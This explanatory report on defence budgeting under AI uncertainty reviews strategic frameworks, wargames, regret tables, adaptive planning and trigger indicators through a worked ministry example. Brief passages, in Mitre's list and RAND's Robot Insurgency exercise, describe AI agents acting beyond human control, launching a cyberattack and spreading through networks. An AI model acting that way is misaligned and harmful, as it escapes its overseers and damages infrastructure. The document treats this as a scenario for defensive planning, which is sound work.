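Planners who start without a framework tend to write chains about that week's news. Several organisations have published frameworks that help planners consider a wider range of effects.

Britain's defence and foreign ministries commissioned an assessment of AI's effects on security and power from RAND's European arm in March 2024. In four weeks, Black, Eken and colleagues (2024) reviewed about 200 sources and interviewed more than 50 officials and experts for *Strategic competition in the age of AI*. The report distinguishes a state's potential for advantage, which includes its economy and armed forces, from its propensity for advantage, which is its ability to turn that potential into results. For example, a ministry could raise its potential by buying excellent security software but still have a low propensity because its duty officer can't reach a general.

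They then consider how effects differ between superpowers, medium powers and small states, and between peacetime cooperation, crises and war. They also look for feedback between levels. This makes their framework the most useful of the three for a mid-sized ally, whose choices differ from those of the United States.

Black and colleagues complain that debates about military AI concentrate on risks at the expense of opportunities, but they only partly correct this. Their table grades ten priority issues by whether each could disadvantage a state short of war, disadvantage it in a conventional war, or cause a catastrophe, so it has no grade for benefits. Six of the issues are harms, such as AI-enabled repression, and the other four, such as changes to the balance between attack and defence, could be harmful or beneficial. Black and colleagues don't estimate dates, and they present the framework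 as a basis for further work.

In Pruet and colleagues' framework, AI could change relations between states by altering their ability to use force and deter attacks, the resources on which their power depends, and their ability to understand what others are doing. For each of these, they list technical questions that AI developers could help answer, such as whether AI will speed up military science or work out secrets from public information.

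In one example, AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster by 2030. By 2040, the research would have made as much progress as it would have in a century at the old rate, and submarines built to stay hidden for decades might be easy to find. Several countries rely on hidden submarines to guarantee they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. The tenfold rate is an assumption, and the example leaves out how navies might respond, such as with decoys or quieter submarines, so a planner would have to work out those responses and their effects.

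Pruet and colleagues also explain why the risk of war could depend on how quickly AI's benefits arrive. They imagine one state that leads in AI and another that is permanently behind. The weaker state can either wait or try to cripple the leader's programme. It has little reason to attack if the leader's advantages arrive gradually, but more reason to attack first if AI could suddenly give the leader a decisive advantage.

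Some invented numbers show how little certainty this requires. Suppose that an attack would cost the weaker state 50 units, waiting would cost it 10 if the leader's advantage grew gradually, and waiting would cost it 200 if the advantage was sudden and decisive. If *p* is the probability of a sudden advantage, waiting is worse when:

200*p* + 10(1 − *p*) > 50

This is true whenever *p* is above about 21%. A government that thought a decisive advantage unlikely could still decide to attack, and it would act on its own estimate of *p* even if that estimate was wrong.

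OpenAI sells AI, and the paper treats computing capacity as a possible foundation of national power, which suits a company that depends on vast amounts of it. The paper also gives AI laboratories an important part in informing governments. Some of its points don't serve the company, such as its warning that a country could weaken itself by investing too much in the wrong kind of AI. It deliberately leaves out AI's effects on human judgement and trust, and says little about narrower systems such as image recognition, which armies already use.

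Mitre's framework consists of five problems that AGI could create for the United States:

- a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that disables an enemy's ability to strike back
- a broad shift in the military and economic sources of national power
- help for non-experts who want to make dangerous weapons
- AI systems that act as independent powers, possibly beyond human control
- instability caused by the race to build AGI.

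Its main use is to catch plans that solve one problem by making another worse. In an interview with RAND, Mitre gave two examples. A crash programme to build AGI might keep the United States ahead but provoke China into racing faster. A moratorium might reduce the danger of uncontrollable AI but let another country take the lead.

The framework has no heading for benefits, although states that adapt well could gain from a shift in power. It also focuses on AGI and the United States. None of its five problems covers what happens in Narrow Club when the ministry's supplier withdraws its software.

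| Framework | What it helps planners notice | What they have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Black and colleagues | Feedback between effects, and differences between large and small states | Dates, and a scale that includes benefits |
| Pruet and colleagues | Sudden advantages, dependence on computing power, and secrets that may not last | Human judgement, narrower AI, and a source with nothing to sell |
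| Mitre | Solutions to one problem that worsen another | Benefits, less advanced AI, and the position of smaller states |

### Comparisons with earlier technologies

Planners can use a framework to decide where to look, but they still need evidence of what might happen there, and history is one source. The Harvard Belfer Center study *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* draws lessons for AI from nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology. Its three goals for American policy are to keep the country's technological lead, support peaceful and commercial uses, and reduce the risk of catastrophe.

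History is useful for showing how an effect could come about. When German chemists learned to make explosives without natural saltpetre, Germany no longer depended on imports of it. Pruet and colleagues use this case to show how a technology can slowly upset alliances by changing which resources a country needs. A planner could ask which resources AI might make less valuable, perhaps certain rare metals, and which of the ministry's allies sell them.

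The result depends heavily on which precedent the planners choose. A comparison with nuclear weapons draws attention to a few powerful states and to facilities that inspectors can find, while one with cyber weapons draws attention to secrecy and to small groups with cheap tools. The planners use both because Gatekeepers looks more like the nuclear precedent and Open Field more like the cyber one.

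The Belfer study also chose technologies that had transformed military affairs. If planners look only at successes, they will conclude that promising technologies usually have major effects. They should include some that didn't, such as the nuclear-powered bomber, which the United States cancelled in 1961 after about 15 years of work.

### Causal diagrams

In a causal diagram, planners write each factor in a box and connect the boxes with arrows. A plus sign on an arrow means the two factors rise and fall together, and a minus sign means they move in opposite directions. A loop of arrows with an even number of minus signs, including zero, is a reinforcing loop, in which a change in one factor leads to further change in the same direction. A loop with an odd number is a balancing loop, which counteracts the change.

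The ministry's diagram has one balancing loop and one reinforcing loop. In the balancing loop, more successful intrusions lead to more spending on defence (+), which leads to fewer successful intrusions (−). In the reinforcing loop, the ministry's faster adoption of AI makes the rival more afraid (+), the rival's fear makes it adopt AI faster (+), and its faster adoption frightens the ministry into adopting AI faster still (+).

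Such a diagram is quick to draw and exposes missing responses, but it shows only the direction of each effect, not its size. If AI increases the number of attacks and also strengthens the defence, one arrow shows successful intrusions rising and another shows them falling. Planners need numbers, or at least a range of them, to tell which effect is larger.

### What games can show

A diagram is also limited to the responses its authors thought of. A wargame or crisis exercise sometimes reveals ones they missed, because other people have to make the decisions.

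*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of Robot Insurgency, a scenario in RAND's series of exercises about crises involving AGI. Exercises in the series take two hours, have 10 to 16 participants and require no preparation. In Robot Insurgency, participants played the senior officials who advise an American president in a crisis. They first faced a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. In the second turn, set about a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were spreading through the world's networks.

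Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, an AI agent or someone else. Many thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to AI agents that had already spread so far. They wanted faster analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, backup systems for critical infrastructure, and a plan prepared in advance for finding and shutting down compromised machines. The ministry would face the same difficulty after an accidental attack, with much less time to find out who was responsible.

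*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a companion report, describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first learned that China was starting a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. An American company then claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support.

Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive responses. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. As in the calculation about attacking first, what people believed about the advantage changed what they were prepared to do, although none of them knew whether the belief was true.

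Another game, Intelligence Rising, lets players explore possible futures for AI over a longer period. Its designers first developed it in 2018 and also use it to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. For *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), a specialist in collecting expert judgements asked the game's three senior facilitators, among other things, what decision-makers need to know about AI's role in the next ten years and how running the game had changed the facilitators' own views. Their answers are useful as the impressions of experienced observers. But if many games end in disaster, that may be partly because the designers wanted players to think about disasters.

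A single run of a game can show that a reaction is possible, because a reasonable person chose it under pressure, but not how likely it is. The designers decide what crisis occurs and what the players know, and the players may be bolder than real ministers because nobody will die if they are wrong.

Four runs are also too few. Even if each were a fair random sample, a reaction that never appeared in them could still occur in up to 53% of such games, at the usual 95% confidence level (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Ten runs would lower that limit only to 26%. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, held ten exercises, with 119 participants, on a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. That many people can suggest a wide range of responses, but a planner still can't use their choices to estimate how often real governments would do the same.

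RAND's earlier use of this method, known as "The Day After", shows why the distinction matters. In the exercises behind RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, participants dealt with an imaginary conflict around the year 2000 between Iran and the United States and its allies, with Saudi Arabia under threat. RAND ran the exercise six times in 1995, revising it along the way. No such war happened, but the exercises still helped refine basic ideas about attacks on information systems, which was their purpose.

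A mid-sized country can hold similar exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet.

### CSET's assessment six years later

Planners can also learn from old assessments of AI, since some of the effects they described have had time to appear. CSET's 2020 study is a good one to check because it lists the developments its analysts expected to be slow or uncertain.

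CSET expected that many of the Pentagon's AI research projects would never be finished, and that others would remain small or reach the troops but go largely unused. It named autonomous ground combat vehicles and unmanned undersea vehicles as areas where progress was uncertain. For the short term, it worried more about systems that didn't work as promised, or that inexperienced soldiers misused, than about machines replacing soldiers.

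Some military technology has since spread quickly. Black and colleagues wrote that by 2024 armed forces were using uncrewed systems in unprecedented numbers, and with increasing autonomy, in Ukraine, the Israel-Hamas war in Gaza, and the Red Sea. This suggests that a war can shorten the time from prototype to use, but it doesn't refute CSET's caution, which was about the Pentagon's own projects and particular kinds of vehicle.

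The other surprise was that the AI on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform came from commercial developers. CSET had based its two-part analysis partly on the Pentagon's science and technology budget. Analysts who follow only military budgets can miss technology that the military gets through commercial subscriptions.

CSET's warnings about safety have held up better. It found that most of the research programmes it examined didn't mention safety or security, and it warned against adopting AI too eagerly. In 2026 the Pentagon's leaders told staff to put speed first, while auditors found most posts in the responsible AI division vacant. CSET also thought that people underestimated AI's value in logistics and maintenance, because reliable supplies help an army fight as well as save money. By 2026 Congress was legislating for AI in both fields, which shows growing interest but doesn't yet show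 that troops are better supplied.

The prediction about failed projects is the hardest to judge, because "many" could mean a fifth of them or four-fifths. If CSET had given a percentage and a date, an analyst could now check the prediction by counting the failed projects. The ministry's planners decide to put a number and a year on every effect they expect.

### The ministry's chain

The planners begin with the networks that run the ministry's supplies. Last year outsiders made 40 serious attempts to break into them, and four succeeded, a rate of 10%. The planners assume that AI will triple the number of attempts by 2029, because one attacker will be able to run many at once. AI will also help the ministry find and repair faults, so a smaller share should succeed. They calculate:

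successful intrusions = number of attempts × success rate

If attacks triple and better defence halves their success rate, successful intrusions rise by half (3 × ½ = 1.5). If defence cuts the rate to a quarter of its current level, they fall by a quarter (3 × ¼ = 0.75). The number of successful intrusions stays the same if the rate falls to a third. The finance ministry official had assumed that three times as many attacks must make the country less safe, while the AI engineer had assumed that better defences must make it safer. Either could be right, depending on how far the success rate falls.

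To estimate how both results would affect supplies, the planners assume that each successful intrusion stops the software at one depot for ten days. In the November test, clerks working by hand delivered about 40% of the normal amount, so each intrusion would reduce deliveries by six days' worth (10 × 0.6). If the ministry met its standard of 60%, the loss would be four days' worth.

| | Last year | Attempts triple, success rate halves | Attempts triple, success rate falls to a quarter |
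|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 40 | 120 | 120 |
| Success rate | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Successful intrusions | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Days' worth of deliveries lost, with 40% by hand | 24 | 36 | 18 |
| Days' worth of deliveries lost, with 60% by hand | 16 | 24 | 12 |

The supply officer notices that 24 appears twice. If the clerks reached the 60% standard, the ministry could suffer 50% more intrusions than last year without losing more deliveries. The calculation leaves out the hours before the clerks start, and assumes they can keep going for ten days, though the ministry has tested them for only three.

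It also assumes that AI doesn't make each intrusion worse. If attackers used AI to disable a depot's software for 14 days in each intrusion, the three intrusions in the last column would cause 42 days of disruption, slightly more than the 40 days caused by last year's four.

A rival planning an invasion can choose the day, so deterrence depends on its chance of stopping the depot that supplies the brigade near the border at that time, not on the yearly total. Suppose the rival would make four attempts on that depot in the month before an invasion at last year's pace, and 12 with AI. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ, where *s* is the success rate and *n* the number of attempts. With four attempts at last year's success rate, the chance is 34%. With 12 attempts, it is 46% if the success rate halves and 26% if it falls to a quarter. The formula assumes that the attempts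 are independent. If all 12 relied on the same fault, the extra attempts would add much less.

Compared with last year, a rival that can win only if the brigade runs out of fuel has more reason to try at 46% and less at 26%. An ally deciding whether to send its own troops to the same border would make a similar calculation.

The retired general points out that a rival acts on what it believes, so a defence deters it only if it knows the defence exists. The ministry can't publish the details of its network security without helping attackers, but it can invite foreign officers to watch a depot supply a brigade by hand. That would show the rival that disabling the software wouldn't stop fuel deliveries.

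To test how the rival might respond to better defences, the planners hold a two-hour game with the general playing the rival. When he learns that the depot has become hard to break into, he instead attacks the small haulage firm that owns half its trucks. The planners had left the firm out of their chain. They can't say how likely the real rival is to think of attacking it, but they phone the firm and learn that one person looks after its computers part-time.

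Finally, they match the results to the scenarios. In Narrow Club, the leading firms can refuse to serve attackers, so attempts may not triple. In Common Tools and Open Field, anyone can download the tools, so tripling seems a cautious guess. In Gatekeepers, where the rival gets new AI first, halving the success rate may be the best the ministry can do.

In Open Field, the ministry could run its own copy of a leading system and perhaps cut the success rate to a quarter. When the minister asks whether the planners expect this, the AI engineer replies that the system would only find the faults, and that the ministry hasn't yet hired the people to repair them.

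## Choosing actions and deciding when to revise them

At the start, the minister signed a two-part question: which division of the budget would leave the country acceptably safe whether AI advances quickly or slowly, and which spending could the ministry still change in 2028? The planners have now taken their four scenarios through all four stages, and they still don't know which scenario will happen. Analysts have developed three methods for choosing without that knowledge.

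| Method | Question it answers best |
|---|---|
| Robust decision making | In which futures would this plan fail, and would another plan fail in fewer? |
| Assumption-based planning | What does this plan take for granted, and what if that is wrong? |
| Adaptive pathways | What should we do first, and when would we have to change course? |

The methods overlap. In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) lists assumption-based planning among the components of robust decision making. A ministry can use all three methods on the same budget.

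### Robust decision making

Robust decision making reverses the "predict-then-act" habit that Danzig criticised. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) proposed starting with a plan that people suggest, then using a computer to search for futures in which it fails. They recommended testing plans against hundreds or even millions of scenarios and preferring a plan that does reasonably well in most of them to one that is best in a single future. They also recommended letting the plan change as information arrives.

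Before the search, analysts sort what they know into four groups. For the ministry, the *levers* are options A, B and C, and the *uncertainties* are the pace of AI progress and the spread of advanced AI. The *measures* are the standards for judging success, such as the four needs. The *relationships* connect the other three. For example, a tripling of attacks reduces fuel deliveries.

A later RAND summary, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describes the work as a cycle of four steps:

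1. Decision-makers agree on their goals, choices and uncertainties.
2. Analysts run each plan through a computer model under many sets of assumptions.
3. They look for the conditions that the failures have in common.
4. Decision-makers judge whether protection against those conditions is worth the cost, then accept the plan or revise it and start again.

RAND used this cycle with a water agency in Southern California whose 2005 plan had left out climate change. In about 120 of 200 simulated cases, the plan cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. High costs came from a combination of at least 10% less rain and snow, at least 3% less of it reaching underground reserves, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than the agency expected.

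The analysts then kept the plan's early steps but had the agency compare projected supply with demand every five years and act if the gap passed a set threshold. The number of high-cost cases fell to about 30. The agency eventually chose a version with more recycling and storage from the start, which had 25. These results come from a model built by the method's own developers, so they don't show how the real agency fared. But the analysts tested the plan with and without the five-year checks on the same 200 cases, so the evidence that checking and adjusting helps is fairly convincing.

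The ministry has no such model and only four scenarios. Lempert and colleagues reasonably call any small set of scenarios arbitrary. The planners can still apply the logic by hand, provided they check how much the answer depends on the scenarios they chose.

### The regret table

The planners score each option from 0 to 100 in each scenario, according to how well the country would meet its four needs and withstand the main hazards up to December 2030. All the scores are invented. For each score, they also calculate the regret:

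regret = best score in that scenario − this option's score

| Scenario | A: fast adoption | B: hardening | C: staged mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow Club (slow, few) | 70 (regret 0) | 60 (10) | 66 (4) |
| Common Tools (slow, spread) | 55 (10) | 65 (0) | 62 (3) |
| Gatekeepers (fast, few) | 90 (0) | 50 (40) | 80 (10) |
| Open Field (fast, spread) | 30 (45) | 75 (0) | 65 (10) |
| Greatest regret | 45 | 40 | 10 |

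Option A does best in Gatekeepers because the staff have learned to work with AI, and even versions that arrive six months late help them keep up with the rival. In Open Field it does very badly, because attackers find faults in the new tools faster than anyone can repair them and the clerks have forgotten how to work by hand. Option B's networks survive Open Field, but in Gatekeepers the rival redirects its forces while the ministry's officers are still planning.

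One rule, from the statistician L. J. Savage, is to choose the option whose greatest regret is smallest. C wins easily by this rule, although it is not the best option in any scenario. Mengesha and colleagues' decision rules count the scenarios in which a capability is useful, whereas regret measures how far an option falls short of the best one in each scenario.

The minister asked about acceptable safety, so the planners also ask for the lowest acceptable score. The minister says 60. Option A falls below 60 in Common Tools and Open Field, and Option B falls below it in Gatekeepers. Option C never falls below 60, although its score of 62 in Common Tools leaves little room for error.

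### What probabilities would change

The planners agreed not to give the scenarios probabilities, but the finance ministry official made no such promise. The official thinks Gatekeepers is much the likeliest and suggests 15% for Narrow Club, 10% for Common Tools, 60% for Gatekeepers and 15% for Open Field. The expected score for option A is then:

0.15 × 70 + 0.10 × 55 + 0.60 × 90 + 0.15 × 30 = 74.5

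The same calculation gives 56.75 for B and 73.85 for C, so A has a fragile lead of 0.65 points. Each percentage point of probability that moves from Gatekeepers to Open Field lowers A's score by 0.6 points and C's by only 0.15. C therefore moves ahead if the chance of Open Field rises from 15% to about 16.5%, a difference too small for anyone to judge.

The probabilities are more useful if the planners ask what someone would have to believe to prefer A. With the official's figures for the two slow scenarios, that person would have to believe Open Field has less than about a one-in-six chance. If the ministry had good reason to think the chance was only 2%, A would lead by more than six points and the minister should probably choose it. The minister and the official can sensibly argue about whether Open Field is that unlikely without agreeing on an exact figure.

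### Objections to the result

The scores are judgements, and the people who made them may have preferred C from the beginning. The planners can't remove this problem, but they can work out how wrong the scores would have to be to change the result. If any one of C's scores were 29 points too high, C's greatest regret would still be the smallest of all the options. By contrast, A would lose its lead in expected score if its 90 in Gatekeepers were two points too high.

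The choice of scenarios matters more. If the planners had left out Open Field, A's greatest regret would be 10, the same as C's. Without Gatekeepers, B would tie with C instead. C wins outright only if both fast scenarios are in the set, so an official who wanted A or B could have helped that option by arguing that one of these scenarios was too far-fetched to include.

Lempert and colleagues note that Savage warned that his rule can give too much influence to an unlikely disaster, that it counts a view the same however few people hold it, and that participants can manipulate the result by lying about their beliefs. A ministry should use the regret table to find weaknesses in its options and prompt debate, but it shouldn't choose an option solely because its maximum regret is the smallest.

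The retired general complains instead that caution can forfeit a large gain. C scores 80 in Gatekeepers and A scores 90. If the rival would attack a country that scored 80 but not one that scored 90, those ten points would matter more than all the other points in the table. Lempert and colleagues accept that robustness doesn't suit everyone. An entrepreneur seeking a fortune, or a leader who sees one brief chance to overturn the existing order, may care most about the few futures with huge gains.

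The planners can't prove the general wrong, so they go back to the first step and revise C. They bring forward to 2027 the purchase of the AI tool that drafts brigade plans, but keep the rule that no AI agent may send orders. They leave C's score at 80 until they have tested whether the change helps.

### Assumption-based planning

Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* describes a way to examine an existing plan. Planners first list the plan's assumptions, including unwritten ones. They then pick out the assumptions that are both *load-bearing* (the plan depends heavily on them) and *vulnerable* (events could plausibly overturn them). For each, they choose a *signpost* that would warn them that the assumption may be failing, a *shaping action* to make it more likely to hold, and a *hedging action* to prepare in case it fails.

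Dewar's example is dinner on a restaurant patio. A forecast of rain is a signpost, and booking the table is a shaping action. Asking a neighbour in advance to lend you a car, in case yours breaks down, is a hedging action.

The method comes from military planning. In 1987 its users noticed that a proposed American doctrine relied on an unstated assumption that the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons, and the doctrine's writers revised it to address this openly. In late 2000 Dewar's team told a manufacturer that it was assuming in its plans that the economic boom would continue. The downturn began before the company had fully considered that the boom might end. Dewar, who developed the method and is the source of both examples, admits that it is difficult to count the surprises a method has prevented, but listing a plan's assumptions takes little effort.

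The ministry's planners list 23 assumptions behind option C and show them to the finance ministry official, who points out that they have also assumed the reserve will still exist in 2028. Option C depends on the reserve more than on anything else. Finance ministries tend to take back unspent money when tax revenue falls, and an untouched reserve is the easiest money to take.

They choose tax revenue as the signpost. As a shaping action, they ask the two ministers to agree in writing to leave the money where it is. As a hedge, they sign contracts in 2027 that let the ministry buy equipment later at a fixed price, so that even half the reserve would pay for something useful.

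They also examine the assumption in Gatekeepers that the American government delays access to new AI but never cuts it off. A complete cut-off would hurt A badly, since its 90 depends on the software. It would hurt C less if the clerks stayed in practice. The planners therefore add regular exercises without the software and ask the foreign ministry to negotiate guaranteed access during a crisis.

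### Adaptive pathways

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) offers a method for putting actions in order, which a list of assumptions doesn't do. The paper tries the method out on water management in the Rhine delta. Planners set a clear objective and list the possible actions. For each action, they identify its *tipping point*, the condition under which it no longer meets the objective, and use scenarios to estimate when that might happen. They then draw the routes from one action to the next on a diagram like a metro map. After comparing the costs and side effects of each route, they choose the first steps and keep the later ones open.

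In a simple example from the paper, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years. One replacement lasts only about five more years, another works for a century in every scenario but one, and two others work for a century in all of them. A planner who looked only at the cost of the first step might choose the five-year replacement without noticing that they would have to pay for another one later.

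The ministry draws a small version of the map. Under option C, it would spend 35% of the budget on adoption and 40% on hardening, and hold 25% in reserve. From C, it could move towards more adoption or more hardening within a year. The planners think moving from A to B would take at least two years, because the clerks would have to relearn procedures that nobody had practised. Being able to change course sooner is an argument for C that was not included in the regret table.

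The map also shows the deadline for releasing the reserve. The slowest purchase takes 18 months to put into service, so money the ministry releases after June 2029 may have no effect before the budget ends in December 2030.

Haasnoot and colleagues think a tipping point's date needs to be only roughly right, such as between 40 and 60 years from now. That is precise enough to plan for a rising sea. A ministry that expects an AI tipping point between 2027 and 2031 has learned much less, because the range covers its whole budget period. AI planners therefore have to rely more on watching for signs of change, and less on estimated dates, than water managers do.

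It is hard to prove that any of this leads to better results. Haasnoot and colleagues quote Dewar's remark that watching one plan over time can't show that the method behind it works, unless there is a competing plan to compare it with. That comparison is hard to make in defence because a country has only one defence budget at a time.

### Who watches what

The planners scored C at 80 in Gatekeepers and 65 in Open Field on the assumption that the ministry would spend the reserve well and in time. If the reserve went unspent, they would lower those scores to 70 and 52. C's greatest regret would still be the smallest, at 23, but C would no longer be acceptable in Open Field. Lempert and colleagues warn that leaders sometimes claim to be adaptive only to put off a hard choice. To prevent this, the ministry needs to decide now what would make it act.

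A signpost needs someone to watch it and a date for the next check. Its trigger needs a value that two people would interpret the same way, and a funded action. Haasnoot and colleagues distinguish four responses: defending the plan without changing it, correcting it, taking advantage of an opportunity, and reassessing the whole plan because its basis no longer holds. The ministry's table includes all four.

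| Signpost | Who checks, and how often | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before the ministry gets new versions of foreign AI | Contracts officer, monthly | More than three months | Defend: move no more depots onto the software, and hold a 30-day exercise without it |
| Serious attempts to break into the supply networks | Duty officer, monthly | Six or more in each of two months running | Correct: release a fifth of the reserve for repair staff |
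| Time by which open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber tasks | Forecasting team, every three months | Under three months, twice running | Take advantage: buy computers to run the ministry's own copy |
| Software projects that AI completes alone | AI engineer, every three months | Two of three trial projects of 80 hours each | Reassess the plan within 30 days |

Nobody listed in the table runs the unit that would receive the money, because a repair team that gets more staff whenever it counts six attacks will probably overcount to reach six.

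### RAND's triggers and the developers' figures

Sarma and colleagues suggest that a government should rethink any plan based on slow progress if AI systems complete several-week software projects on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Both events are worth watching, but neither is defined precisely enough to use yet.

If "several weeks" means at least two, or 80 working hours, a time horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 would reach that length around the end of 2026 if it doubles every four months, or in July 2027 if it doubles every seven. Those dates are for a 50% success rate. Under the simple curve from the capabilities assessment, an 80% success rate would require a horizon four times as long, which would come 8 to 14 months later. METR's measurements are also unreliable at these lengths, and its three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol (11, 71 and more than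 270 hours) fall on both sides of 80. The ministry therefore plans its own trial, in which AI systems attempt three old maintenance jobs on a copy of the supply software. The sample is tiny, but it consists of work the ministry needs done.

The best-known figures on the automation of research come from Anthropic. In September 2026 the company said that its Claude models "lead" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). In its own post that month on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share for February at under 1% and noted that its own models had made the ratings. If the share rose by the same amount over another six months, it would pass 50% by about February 2027.

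A different figure is already well past 50%. Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, but people still have to review it, and this has become the bottleneck. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and the ministry also met it with its brigade plans. If writing code took 40% of researchers' time and AI reduced that to nothing, their work as a whole would be only about 1.7 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.6). An official could say that the trigger has been met or that it hasn't, depending on whether "research" means writing the code or leading the work.

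The one outside check so far is by METR, which studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from August to October 2026. It concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, in the Argentine newspaper Diario Popular, gives METR's estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in the company's research, though it considered that share very uncertain. In informal polls, some employees said the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, and the gap between that figure and METR's is another reason to distrust staff's own estimates.

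METR's estimate also has weaknesses. Its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Diario Popular reports that Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, admitted the cuts make the work harder to verify, but said publishing the details could help other developers go faster. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which gave it a reason to look fast, although its chief executive was also calling for the industry to slow down.

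A planner can reasonably believe that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, because the company's figures and an outside review agree. The exact share is much less trustworthy, and it describes only one company. The planners conclude that neither of RAND's triggers has clearly fired, but that both could easily do so in the first year of the budget. They schedule a full reassessment for July 2027 instead of waiting for a trigger to fire.

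Sarma and colleagues also warn against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that start a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten tests meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People disagree about what a milestone means when it is reached, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. The ministry follows this warning for large or permanent changes, which need a review first, but lets cheap and reversible actions, such as an exercise without software, start automatically.

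### False alarms, late alarms and worn-out indicators

People soon learn to ignore a trigger that is too sensitive. Outsiders made 40 serious attempts on the supply networks last year, or 3.3 a month. Even if that rate never changed and the attempts came at random, a trigger set at six attempts in a month would have a 79% chance of firing at least once in the year. Requiring two such months in a row delays the alarm by a month but reduces the chance of a false one to about 14% a year. If attempts really tripled to ten a month, the stricter rule would still have an 87% chance of firing within the first two months.

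An accurate alarm can also come too late. The ministry needs nine months to hire and train repair staff, and checking only every three months can delay the alarm by up to three more, so the trigger has to be set for a year ahead. Suppose C would fail once AI systems had a time horizon of 320 hours. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it grows 3.3-fold in a year, so the trigger should be about 97 hours. If it doubles every four months, it grows eightfold, and the trigger should be 40 hours.

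The AI engineer reminds the planners that they promised to test the winning budget against a sudden acceleration. She proposes a doubling time of two months, and METR's findings about Anthropic make this harder to dismiss. At that rate, the horizon would grow 64-fold in a year. The trigger would have to be at five hours, which leading systems had passed by early 2026, so no alarm could come early enough. The planners respond by moving the money for hiring repair staff from the reserve to the 2027 budget. This helps in Common Tools and Open Field too, but it leaves less money for surprises, and the engineer still doubts that C would survive an acceleration.

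Indicators also stop measuring progress once AI systems saturate them. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes CORE-Bench, a test of whether AI can reproduce the results of published research. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. The hardest tier of FrontierMath was also saturated by September 2026.

When an indicator is saturated, its score stops rising, and a hurried official could mistake that for a sign that progress has slowed and Narrow Club has arrived. The forecasting team therefore records "no change" and "can no longer measure" as different results. It chooses a replacement for any test once the best score reaches 80%. It also never relies on a test alone, and tracks measures such as attacks on the ministry's networks, which have no maximum score.

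### Presenting the result

Leaders often want a single answer, and planners should give them one and show them what would change it. Lempert and colleagues describe how RAND did this well in a debate about terrorism insurance. In 2007 the U.S. Congress was deciding whether to renew a law under which the government backed insurers against very large attacks, and it wanted to know whether the law cost taxpayers money.

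The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had concluded that the federal terrorism insurance law cost taxpayers money, because they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. RAND's analysts varied 17 uncertain factors and found that two mattered most: the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion of damage, and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. They plotted these two factors against each other and shaded the area where the law saved taxpayers money, which was most of the chart. Congress renewed the law. RAND says its analysis contributed significantly to the debate, which is plausible but is RAND's own view.

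In *Future-Proofing U.S. Nuclear Policy*, Nelson and Kvaratskhelia (2026) take a similar approach to a planned nuclear-armed cruise missile for submarines, which is unlikely to enter service before the mid-2030s. The Biden administration cancelled the missile and Congress brought it back. Nelson and Kvaratskhelia argue that experts disagree less about the facts than about how future crises would unfold. They assess the missile in four possible versions of the 2030s to separate the judgements that hold in all of them from those that depend on one.

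The ministry's planners put their result on one page. They recommend C because it is the only option that scores above 60 in all four scenarios. They say A would be better if the chance of Open Field were below about one in six, and that C fails if the finance ministry takes the reserve or the triggers come too late. They list what the minister couldn't easily undo, starting with scrapping the paper procedures. They put the regret table on the back and replace the word "invented" with the names of the people who made the scores. At the bottom, they quote the engineer's objection about acceleration and the general's about caution.

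The minister chooses C and asks why the planners couldn't have recommended it a year ago. They could have, but they wouldn't have known about the haulage firm, the night watch or the reserve.

### A test for reviewers

Someone who had no part in an assessment can judge it fairly quickly by asking seven questions. A "no" to any of them is a reason to send the assessment back.

1. Does it name the decision, the person who will make it and the date?
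2. Could two very different purchases meet each need?
3. Would at least two of the scenarios lead the government to spend its money differently?
4. Does every finding about AI have a date, a range and a level of confidence?
5. Does it say where the recommended option does worst, and what would make another option better?
6. Does every trigger have a value, a person watching it, and an action that can finish in time?
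7. Does it record a serious disagreement in the words of the person who disagreed?

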